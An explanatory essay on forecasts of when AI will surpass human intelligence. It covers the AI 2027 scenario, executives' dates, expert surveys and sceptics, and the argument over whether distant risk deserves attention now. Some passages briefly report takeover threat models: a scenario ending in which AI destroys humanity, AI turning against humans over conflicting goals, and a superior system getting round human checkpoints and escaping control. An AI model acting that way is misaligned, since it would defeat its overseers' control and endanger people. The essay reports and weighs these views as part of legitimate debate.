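Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, does not depend on computing reaching a particular price. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives it a month-by-month timetable in a story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on building AI to speed up its own research.

In the scenario, OpenBrain's AI speeds up the company's progress on algorithms by 50% in early 2026, so a week's work achieves what would otherwise take a week and a half. By January 2027 a new model has tripled the pace. In March the company has a "superhuman coder", which Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, described on the Lawfare podcast as an AI as good as the best human coder but much faster and cheaper. OpenBrain uses these coders to build exercises that teach the AI skills it still lacks, such as judging which experiments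 are worth running. During 2027 the AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to "eclipsing all humans at all tasks".

The numbers in the story are more restrained than the plot. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its coder, which *AI 2027* equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. That is the labour of 1.5 million such people, yet it makes algorithmic progress only four times faster, because extra coding labour brings diminishing returns and other parts of the research hold it up. Algorithms account for about half of AI progress, with the rest coming from more computing power. If the supply of computing power grows no faster than before, overall progress speeds up by

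½ × 1 + ½ × 4 = 2.5 times

On this view, improvement also runs into limits. If human researchers would exhaust an approach in five to ten years, an AI working a hundred times faster would exhaust it in 18 to 37 days. The argument requires only that the limits lie well above human ability.

Whether they do, and whether AI can learn to choose experiments as well as run them, are the points most open to dispute. AI 2027 forecasts the arrival of the superhuman coder by extrapolating METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete. It had no trend to extend for what happens afterwards, and its stated uncertainty grows substantially after 2026. It says the changes it describes in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so they might take five years instead of one.

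They did not all expect the story to come true on time. They chose 2027 because it was their mode, the single most likely year, but their medians were later. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and every later year less can consider it the most likely year and still think it is 80% likely to be wrong. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median of 2027 for the intelligence explosion when the project began and 2028 by the time it appeared. In *Introducing AI 2027*, his co-author Scott Alexander explained that they kept the original date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and because "it would be annoying to change". In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledged that vague claims are more likely to be true than a detailed story, but said that working through a detailed case is useful even if that case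 is unlikely.

### Dates from the heads of AI companies

Company leaders have made shorter statements, usually with less reasoning. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* collected several in late 2025.

| Speaker | When | What will happen | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Early 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | 2026 or 2027 |
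| Elon Musk, xAI | Late 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single human | End of 2025 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Late 2024 | AI that exceeds all humans combined, which he called "100%" certain | 2030 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2025 | AGI, "probably" | End of President Trump's term, in January 2029 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 2025 | Superintelligence, which he called "in sight" | No date |

These similar-sounding forecasts describe different levels of ability. Altman's AGI might only match people, Amodei's systems would surpass nearly all of them, and Musk's second prediction is for AI that surpasses humanity as a whole. Musk's first deadline has passed, but in the spring of 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel still treated AGI as a future event, even though its definition sets a lower bar than Musk's.

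Gizmodo contrasted the leaders' optimism with an earlier round of the same panel, in which experts gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance. That scenario included prize-worthy novels, new cures for cancer and years of research done in days. Altman could be right about AGI even if not all of that happens. Despite the headline about disagreement, 23% is also a high probability for such a large upheaval.

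### Who gains from an early date

Leaders of AI companies have a financial reason to predict rapid progress, since a company that seems a few years away from replacing most office workers can raise more money than one that sells a useful writing aid. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, grants that these leaders have reason to hype their work, and that people who expect AI to succeed are the ones who end up running AI companies. But it argues that they also see the next generation of systems before anyone else, and that they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic.

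People with no shares to sell have also moved their dates closer. The median date that published AI researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence became 13 years earlier between surveys in 2022 and 2023. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers compete to make accurate forecasts, the median date for AGI was about 50 years away in 2020. By February 2026 it was 2033, though that was two years later than the median a year before. Kurzweil first published his 2029 date in 1999, well before companies were promoting AI chatbots.

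This shows that an early date isn't just a sales pitch, but it gives much less support to the dates in the table. The researchers' median was still 2047, about twenty years after Amodei's. They also put the chance of AI doing an AI researcher's job by 2033 at only 5%, which is hard to reconcile with *AI 2027*. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, gave a 28% chance of AGI by 2030, which is much closer to the companies' view. But Lifland was one of the group's leaders, so its forecast and *AI 2027* are not independent evidence. 80,000 Hours also suspects that people who enter AI forecasting contests are already unusually interested in AI.

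Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote of the companies' predictions that "it is not just hype" and said they did not want to hype AI themselves. In one ending of their story, AI destroys humanity, which seems unlikely to attract customers. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. Signing it did not commit them to a date, but people who want to stop a product have no commercial reason to exaggerate how soon it will arrive.

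### Why chatbots persuade people

Most people who expect AI to pass human intelligence soon have probably used a chatbot but never read Kurzweil or *AI 2027*. For decades, an AI program did one job, and one that beat the world chess champion couldn't write a letter. Now a single program can explain a tenancy agreement, translate a recipe, help with algebra homework and write a wedding speech. To someone who has watched it do all that in an afternoon, general intelligence seems to be here already and only needs to be made more reliable. Kurzweil wrote in his 2024 book that the subject had been remote from his readers' daily lives in 2005, but that tens of millions of people had now likely tried such systems themselves.

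This is reasonable evidence, and anyone who dismisses it has to explain why breadth, which AI lacked for so long, no longer matters. Its weakness is that users mostly see AI do the tasks they think to ask for, which are short and suit a conversation. Even *AI 2027*, whose case is helped by stressing what AI can do, describes its imagined model of early 2026 as knowing more facts than any human while failing at simple tasks that take a long time, such as finishing an unfamiliar video game. It compares the model to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". A person who knew that much could also plan a week's work, so people who judge a chatbot as they would a person are likely to overestimate it.

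### From forecast to headline

Magazine covers, long explanatory essays such as the one on the website Wait But Why in 2015, and forums such as Reddit's r/singularity have spread these dates to people who never read the original works. *AI 2027* reached an unusually large audience directly. By its authors' count, almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks.

Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine* gave a general audience Kurzweil's full argument in his own words, including the doubling times. In *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*, Molloy (2001) set out to post Kurzweil's whole essay to an internet mailing list in case it disappeared from the web. A blog post, *Ray Kurzweil -- Moore's law extrapolations* (2004), listed only four of the essay's dates. Kurzweil had written that $1,000 would buy the capacity of a human brain "around the year 2023", which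 the list changed to "in 2023". The post also attributes the dates to Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, although Kurzweil had argued that his trend was older than transistors and would outlast them. It does make clear that the dates are for hardware.

In 2024 PC Gamer reported on Kurzweil's interview with the Guardian under the unqualified headline *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*. ZME Science quotes him being more careful in that interview about when AI would reach human level, which he defined as matching the most skilled humans in a particular field. He expected this by 2029 "in most respects", but allowed a few more years for abilities such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays.

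The date in *AI 2027* was reported less accurately. *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year for AI to overtake people and included two endings, only one of which is a catastrophe. Summarizing it at the launch, Alexander said that AI could move against humans as early as 2030 if its goals turned out to conflict with theirs. In January 2026 an article reposted on a blog, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), reported that Kokotajlo had "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". The article replaced AI surpassing people with AI killing them, narrowed a range of years to one month, and dropped the condition that AI's goals conflict with people's. In the scenario, April 2027 is when OpenBrain's safety team tries to train its new model to behave.

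That article was one of several about a supposed delay. Kokotajlo and his colleagues had published a new forecasting model, and the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reproduced the headline of the Guardian's report on it. The opening paragraph correctly states that the revised date was for AI that can write code without human help. The subheading of eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called this "the Timeline for Humanity's End".

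The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the coverage contained "substantial errors". Several newspapers had compared the old mode with a new median, which makes a forecast appear to have moved later even if nobody has changed their mind. They had also attributed the dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although the default settings were Lifland's. The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The forecasts had moved later during 2025, as the newspapers reported, but by less than the headlines implied. In the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier again.

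## The view that it is far off or will never happen

Many people reject these dates. Some expect AI to pass human intelligence much later, because they think the work is harder than Kurzweil or the AI companies suppose. Others think it will never happen, usually because they believe machines lack something that people have. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) held the first view but not the second. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he doubted Kurzweil's exponential trends, but he wrote that if machines ever pressed for their rights with originality and wit, people would have to grant them. The two views can be hard to tell apart in surveys. Most of the Swedes surveyed by Fors Connolly and colleagues said that machines will not do every job, but some of them may have meant only that it will take a very long time.

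### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves (2011) argued against Kurzweil in a well-known article, *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They accepted that a singularity might one day occur but thought it would be "a very long time coming". They agreed with Kurzweil that fast hardware is not enough, but argued that nobody can write the necessary software without first understanding how human thinking works.

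They also argued that this understanding becomes harder to extend as it grows, a problem they called the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they observed that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons. A neuroscientist who has mapped one circuit may therefore have to start again on its neighbour.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three ways of getting the software: understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. The complexity brake applies most directly to the first. Allen and Greaves thought that copying a brain would require much the same understanding, since a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that engineers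 can use scans to model and simulate systems they do not understand.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that the two men had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his 2005 book. He also argued, as he had in a dispute with the biologist PZ Myers the year before, that the brain's design cannot contain more information than the genome that produces it. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) recounts that he put the genome at about 50 million bytes once its repetitions are compressed, roughly the size of a dozen songs. Kurzweil and Myers agreed that nobody can work out how the brain functions by reading the genome. Kurzweil claimed that the design is simple enough for engineers to master, because much of the brain's detail comes from growth and learning.

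Allen and Greaves's complexity brake and Kurzweil's exponential growth can both be real. If each step in understanding is twice as hard as the last, and researchers' tools double in power every two years, then every step takes two years and progress continues at a steady pace. If each step is four times as hard as the last, every step takes four years. The date when AI exceeds human intelligence depends on how these two rates compare and how many steps remain. Allen and Greaves did not measure either.

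Progress since 2011 has weakened their premise about understanding. Engineers build a language model by writing a fairly short program that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. They have no scientific theory of human thinking and understand only part of what the finished model does, yet it can hold a conversation and write software. This method is close to the third route, building from scratch, which Allen and Greaves gave too little weight. Their forecast that no singularity will arrive by 2045 could still prove correct.

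### Performance and competence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that people misjudge machines by mistaking performance for competence. Someone who can drive a taxi across Tokyo can almost certainly drive one across Osaka, but Brooks argues that people go wrong when they see a machine do one thing on one occasion and assume it has the general ability a person would need to do it. In a 2018 interview, Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence*, he described a news story announcing that driverless cars had arrived in Tokyo. The story turned out to be about one taxi that made four round trips a day on a fixed route, with a person in the driver's seat.

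Unlike most sceptics, Brooks published a long list of predictions with dates attached, on 1 January 2018, and has scored it every year since. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* updated the list in the summer of 2026.

| What Brooks predicted in 2018 | His date | Position in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Popular press runs stories that the era of deep learning is over | By 2020 | Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, went on to produce today's language models |
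| Conversational agent that keeps long-term context and avoids obvious repetition | Laboratory version no earlier than 2023, in use by 2025 | Roughly on time, if chatbots qualify |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Holding: the market leader, Waymo, served five major cities in 2025 |
| Driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere within an area of one major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Depends on whether remote human help is allowed |
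| Robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Holding: no solid demonstration of even one such task |
| AI with a continuing existence, at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
| Robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |
| Robot that understands its own existence as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

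Brooks has been right about robots, and he now thinks he was too optimistic about several of them. But a "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event comes early, so any delay counts in his favour, whatever the cause. His forecast about deep learning was about newspaper stories, which may well have appeared, but anyone who used it as a guide to the technology would have missed the most important development of the following years.

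The two taxi predictions show how much the scoring depends on definitions. For the 50-city forecast, Brooks generously counts Waymo's cars as driverless even though remote staff can intervene. By that standard, his 2032 forecast looks as if it has already failed, since Waymo carries passengers around San Francisco. It survives only if "driverless" means no remote help, or if "anywhere" is taken strictly. (Brooks reports that a Waymo recently failed to take him to his own house.)

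### From capability to use

Waymo also illustrates how long a working invention can take to spread. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a self-driving car on a motorway near Munich. He first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012, and the company's fleet is still tiny compared with the total number of cars in San Francisco. He estimates that even software usually takes twenty years or more to reach mass use, and that the technologies which reshaped the world economy needed over fifty years of large-scale deployment. When a reader suggested that AI might be faster, he called this the "this time is different" mistake. His examples support caution, but they are all technologies that eventually succeeded, and they cannot rule out a faster one.

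The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this argument to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products and adopting those products, and they expect adoption to take decades. Electric power barely affected productivity for nearly forty years after the first power stations, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way they worked to make use of it. Hospitals, courts and banks have further reasons to adopt AI slowly, since mistakes there can do serious harm and someone is legally responsible for them.

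Whether slow adoption delays the crossover depends on how the crossover is defined. Grace and colleagues asked when it would be feasible, and slow adoption does not directly change that date. It matters a great deal, though, to someone who wants to know when office jobs will disappear. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that capability itself could be delayed, because a lot of knowledge about how to do a job is not written down, and AI may have to learn it by doing the work, only as fast as organisations allow. This is plausible for nursing or managing a factory, but much less so for mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answer in seconds.

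### What language models lack

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are the wrong route to human-level AI. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports his argument from February 2026 that an intelligent system needs a "world model", an internal simulation with which it can predict the results of its actions. He pointed out that no robot can yet do what a cat can do.

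He also has a numerical argument, which Yang Liang (2026), in *LeCun: Training AI on Text Alone Can Never Reach Human-Level Intelligence*, reports for the Chinese site DoNews. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or word-sized pieces of text, at about three bytes each. This comes to somewhat under 100 trillion bytes, nearly all the text publicly available online. A child of four has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerve has carried about two million bytes a second:

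16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

or about 115 trillion. So a small child has seen as much data as the largest models have read. LeCun concludes that text alone will never be enough.

The arithmetic is correct but only weakly supports that conclusion. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so a byte of visual data may contain far less new information than a byte of text. Children born blind develop human intelligence without any of this visual data, though they also learn about the physical world through touch, hearing and movement. "Never" also applies only to training on text alone, and AI companies already train models on images and sound. LeCun expects machines to reach human-level intelligence by another route, and in 2026 he raised $1.03 billion for a company pursuing it, so he too has a commercial interest.

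In the February speech, LeCun said that systems cannot act on their own without predicting consequences, and that language models cannot do this. Taken literally, the claim was false, because companies were already selling systems built on language models that acted on their own. He may have meant that such systems cannot act reliably, which is harder to refute. According to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he accepts that language models are becoming very good at writing code but denies that this will lead to human-level intelligence.

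The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known AI sceptic, puts more weight on reliability. In an interview with The Asia Business Daily, *AGI Is Possible, but Today's AI Is Only a Pattern Recogniser* (2026), he said that language models do well on material like what they have seen but fail in unfamiliar situations. He thinks AGI is possible, but that it will require combining neural networks with older, rule-based AI, as well as ideas that nobody has had yet. He called short-term fears about jobs exaggerated, but thought it likely that AI would be replacing human labour in earnest in twenty years, or about 2046. Grace and colleagues found a median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence. Although the two events differ, Marcus's expectations seem much closer to the average AI researcher's than to "never".

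Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, says he correctly warned in 2023 that OpenAI would lose its lead, that price wars would follow and that profits would be hard to make. By his account, prices have since fallen, competition has grown and profits "remain elusive". These predictions were about the AI industry, however, and the technology can keep improving through price wars, as aircraft have.

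Marcus's forecast about capability looks weaker. In an October 2025 lecture, described in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he argued that the benefits of training ever larger models on ever more data had begun to fade, yet benchmark scores kept climbing through 2026. He does not accept such scores as proof of general intelligence. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus require dependable performance in new situations and resistance to systematic failure, and they object to definitions based on the share of paid work that AI can do. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel uses such a definition, so Marcus could consistently deny that AGI had arrived even if AI met the panel's definition.

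### Reasons for "never"

A machine could do every task better than people and feel nothing. If exceeding human intelligence is defined by performance on tasks, then arguments that machines cannot have experiences don't affect when AI will do so. People who claim it never will have to identify something that machines will never be able to do.

As a claim about capability, the view that machines only imitate implies that a system trained on human writing cannot get beyond what people have already written. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, who share the suspicion that machines imitate, acknowledge that language models have produced correct solutions to some open problems in mathematics. Chess programs have also become stronger than any human by playing against themselves, with no human games to copy.

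In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) describes intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible. He rejects a commentary in *Nature* that credited language models with general intelligence because they perform well across many fields. He argues that engineers designed these systems to produce the outward signs of thought, and that using those signs as a test is therefore circular. This is a good objection to judging a machine by how human its conversation seems, but it has little force where the result can be checked independently, as with a mathematical proof, which is valid or not regardless of what went on inside its author.

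The argument that intelligence needs a body does concern capability. Plumbing and nursing plainly require a body, and LeCun's comparison with a cat suggests that common sense about the physical world may too. But engineers can give machines cameras, arms and legs. If the argument is correct, we should expect human-level AI later, because it has to wait for better robots.

People who think AI will never exceed human intelligence most often treat consciousness as the decisive obstacle. Mind Matters (2020), a website of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, reports a panel at which the engineer Robert Marks argued that nobody can upload to a computer what no algorithm can calculate, and that consciousness appears to be such a thing. If he is right, computers will not be conscious. That would keep them from exceeding human capability only if some task requires consciousness,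 and past claims of this kind have a poor record. Chess once seemed to require distinctively human thought, but programs that nobody considers conscious now beat every grandmaster.

LeCun raises a different objection, that humans do not have general intelligence. In his view, people are "extremely specialised" and think themselves general because they can imagine only the problems they are able to understand. Computers already far surpass them at chess and route planning. If the single scale of intelligence that Chalmers assumed does not exist, machines surpass humans at different abilities at different times, and did so for some abilities decades ago. This is a strong objection to any date given without a definition, but not to a date for high-level machine intelligence, which machines could reach whether or not intelligence is one quantity.

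The writer Kevin Kelly similarly objected that the singularity will always seem near, because no point on a smooth exponential curve is special. Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that he meant the event horizon of a black hole, where nothing becomes infinite but an outside observer has difficulty seeing past it. This defends the metaphor but somewhat weakens the case for a particular date, since a limit on what people can foresee may recede as they approach it.

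### "Always twenty years away"

A popular argument holds that experts have predicted human-level AI in about twenty years ever since the field began, so the latest prediction deserves no more belief than the first. That record is a reason to trust forecasters less. But if they would have said "twenty years" whether or not it was true, their prediction isn't evidence that human-level AI is either near or far off.

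Talking computers had the same reputation. In *The AI Illusion*, the speech researcher Roberto Pieraccini (2026) recalls that in the 1990s he and his colleagues thought natural spoken conversation with machines was a few years away, and that they kept saying so for decades. Bill Gates predicted at different times that speech recognition would become mainstream by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015. In Pieraccini's account, meeting those early expectations took nearly thirty more years and "a completely different technology". Anyone who concluded in 2015 that natural spoken conversation with machines would never happen would have been wrong within about a decade. The case also gives LeCun and Marcus some support, because the optimists were wrong about the method as well as the date.

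Repeated failure is more informative when people keep trying the same remedy. Marcus says that for 25 years he has heard researchers promise to fix AI's unreliability next year with a little more data. More data has helped a great deal, though not enough to satisfy him, so the unmet promises are weaker evidence against it than if researchers had tried it each time and it had never helped.

One can estimate how much seventy years of failure should count by themselves. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard formula for the chance of something that has never yet happened, for use when one knows nothing except how many attempts have failed. Treating each year as one attempt, it gives the chance of success within the next twenty years as

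20 ÷ (70 + 20 + 1) ≈ 22%

The formula treats every year alike, so it leaves out everything learned about AI between 1956 and 2026. Even on the assumption that researchers are no closer now than they were in 1956, the long record of failure leaves about a one-in-five chance of human-level AI within twenty years. Another twenty years of failure would lower that chance only to 18%.

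## The view that it is too distant to matter now

Someone can accept that AI will exceed human intelligence and still think that nobody should spend time on it today. The AI researcher Andrew Ng gave the best-known version of this view in 2015, when he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

### Overpopulation on Mars

In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, which Robohub (2015) reposted on 27 February, a journalist pressed Ng on the dangers of superintelligent machines. Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He was explaining his choice of work, although people usually repeat the comparison as a joke. Hundreds of years from now, he said, people may have settled Mars, and pollution there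 may be killing them. He imagined someone asking how he could not care about those deaths, and answered that "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

Ng thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, but said he didn't know. When asked about the next 40 years, he gave no date but said human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He cited machine translation programs, which had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He was more worried that machines would take people's jobs.

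Others left out much of this when they quoted Ng. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that Ng used the line again at a conference a year later, this time about "killer robots". Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne (2017), in *AI's Promise and Risks*, contrast an open letter about autonomous weapons with a version of the line ending "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out". A weapon that picks its own targets doesn't have to exceed human intelligence, so the centuries Ng had in mind in 2015 don't make such weapons a distant concern.

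A commenter on the discussion site Slashdot put it more personally, writing that superintelligent AI will probably never come and that if it does, "it will be long past our time". Not expecting to live to see it is different from thinking that work on it would be wasted. Whether it would come after the commenter's lifetime also depends on the commenter's age. The median forecast of 2047 that Grace and colleagues found for high-level machine intelligence is within the likely lifetime of most people now under fifty.

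### Four premises

Ng's remarks, together with what later writers have added, amount to an argument with four premises:

1. AI will not exceed human intelligence for decades at least.
2. Work done now cannot help, because nobody knows what design the eventual machines will have.
3. Attention is scarce, and the harms that AI does today need it.
4. People living closer to the event will know more and can deal with it better.

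The conclusion is that people should leave the subject alone for now.

The date has respectable support, including the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's expert median of 2050 for AGI, if it arrives this century.

The claim that early work cannot help is the most powerful of the four, because if it is true, it applies whether the event is ten years away or five hundred, and the other claims are hardly needed. Ng had a good case for it in 2015. Researchers at Google did not publish the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's chatbots, until 2017, so safety engineers in 2015 had nothing like it to test. People who take the dangers of AI seriously also see a risk in acting too early. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, warns that doing so can entrench measures that don't work, though it adds that waiting for conclusive evidence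 can leave society exposed.

Regulators have limited staff. If a data-protection office with twelve investigators assigned four to superintelligence, it would have eight left for people a faulty program has refused a loan. Those people have already filed complaints, while nobody can yet say whom a superintelligence might harm or how.

The best reason to leave the problem to later people is that they may get plenty of warning. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this as an argument from checkpoints. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the energy and chips it runs on, automate the whole economy or give it access to terrible weapons. They could stop at any of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, advised people simply not to build a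 malevolent, all-powerful computer.

Swoboda and colleagues agree that people can make choices before a superintelligence exists, but they doubt that the later checkpoints would work, since a system far better than people at planning and persuasion could probably find a way around them. Earlier warnings help only if somebody is watching for them. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of alarm about AI, later proposed a list of warning signs that included fully self-driving cars and limited versions of Turing's test. Waymo's taxis and today's chatbots arguably meet both, so people who planned to wait for these signs before worrying may have less reason to wait.

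### A poll of 80 experts

Etzioni's best-known contribution is a poll from 2016, when he ran the Allen Institute for AI. Walsh took his definition of superintelligence from it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a single question on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are researchers honoured for a long record of significant work. It gave them the definition and asked when "we will achieve Superintelligence". Eighty (41%) replied.

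| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Of the respondents, 92.5% thought superintelligence was that far away or ruled it out, and he presented the result as showing that few experts consider AI a threat to humanity.

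The 113 fellows who did not reply might have answered differently, but the larger problem is that the answer most respondents chose, "more than 25 years", is very broad. In March 2016, it meant any time after March 2041, which includes Kurzweil's date of 2045.

Within weeks, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked his respondents about a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked about one in an earlier poll of highly cited AI researchers, and more than half of those respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, and was surprised to find his answer used as evidence that he saw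 no danger. He and Dafoe added that Etzioni's poll could have run under the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* Etzioni was criticising, thought that experts gave too little weight to late dates, and had written that his case did not depend on a breakthrough being close.

Dafoe and Russell then asked whether people should ignore catastrophic risks because most experts think they are more than 25 years away. By that logic, they wrote, people should also ignore climate change. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a distant date is reason enough to ignore a risk. It is a weaker answer to Ng. Carbon dioxide emitted today will still be warming the planet in 2060, so cutting emissions now certainly helps, but he doubted that research on AI in 2016 would help in 2060.

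Dafoe and Russell had a partial answer to that doubt. They wrote that the danger comes from deploying a system more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, when its behaviour is unpredictable and perhaps irreversible. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described this problem in 1960 without knowing how such a system would be designed, so at least one important question can be studied before the design is known. But Dafoe and Russell also wrote that nobody had solved the problem, and a defender of Ng could reply that 56 years of foresight had produced little beyond a clear statement of it. The evidence supports the premise that early work is worth less than later work, which is a weaker premise than Ng's. How much less depends partly on lead time, which is the basis of the case for starting early.

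In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He defended the poll as unique data but did not defend the 25-year horizon.

Etzioni was also on the 17-member panel behind another much-quoted statement that September. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), the first report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel noted that nobody had built a machine with self-sustaining long-term goals. Its sponsors had asked it to look about fifteen years ahead at life in North American cities, so "imminent" covers only the period to 2030. The panel still wanted more public and private money for research on AI's effects, and wanted the debate about jobs to begin immediately.

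### Competition for attention

After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, critics of AI warnings argued less about timing and more about which other problems the warnings might draw attention away from. In May 2023, many leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) replied that global priorities should be urgent as well as important. It pointed to the ongoing pandemic, the imminent threat of nuclear war created by Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and climate change, which had probably begun to be catastrophic. It also argued that if the signatories really believed existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should have shut down their data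 centres that day.

A few weeks later, *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors thought talk of all-powerful machines encourages countries to race to build them and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the discussion of regulation. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, likewise argued that a focus on "long-term imagined risks" does a disservice to people whom AI is already harming, and they listed data centres' use of water and energy among the harms. An article in *Scientific American* accused corporate laboratories of directing regulators towards imaginary scenarios. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a finding by a British House of Lords committee that apocalyptic fears are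 exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, although the committee would not rule out catastrophe.

The philosopher Huw Price answered the *Nature* editorial with a rule from risk management. The more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it (Price 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could destroy the human species. His rule is a strong objection to dismissing the danger as merely speculative, but it has less to do with when to act. A risk far above Price's limit can still be left until 2040 if nothing done before then would reduce it.

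The attention argument also assumes that work on AI's present problems competes with work on its longer-term dangers. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a group of critics contend that dealing with present problems, such as the military misuse of AI, would also counter longer-term dangers. Brauner and Chan, who take extinction seriously, likewise say in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent it. A law requiring companies to test their systems before release may catch both a biased hiring program and a dangerous system. But the overlap is incomplete. Swoboda and colleagues, who find the distraction argument largely unsupported, give the example of removing biased and abusive text from training data, which may help people now but do little against a system that escapes human control.

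They also point to politics. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which is the reverse of what the distraction argument would predict. Such examples show that legislators can still act on present harms. They cannot show how much more legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. (One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks.)

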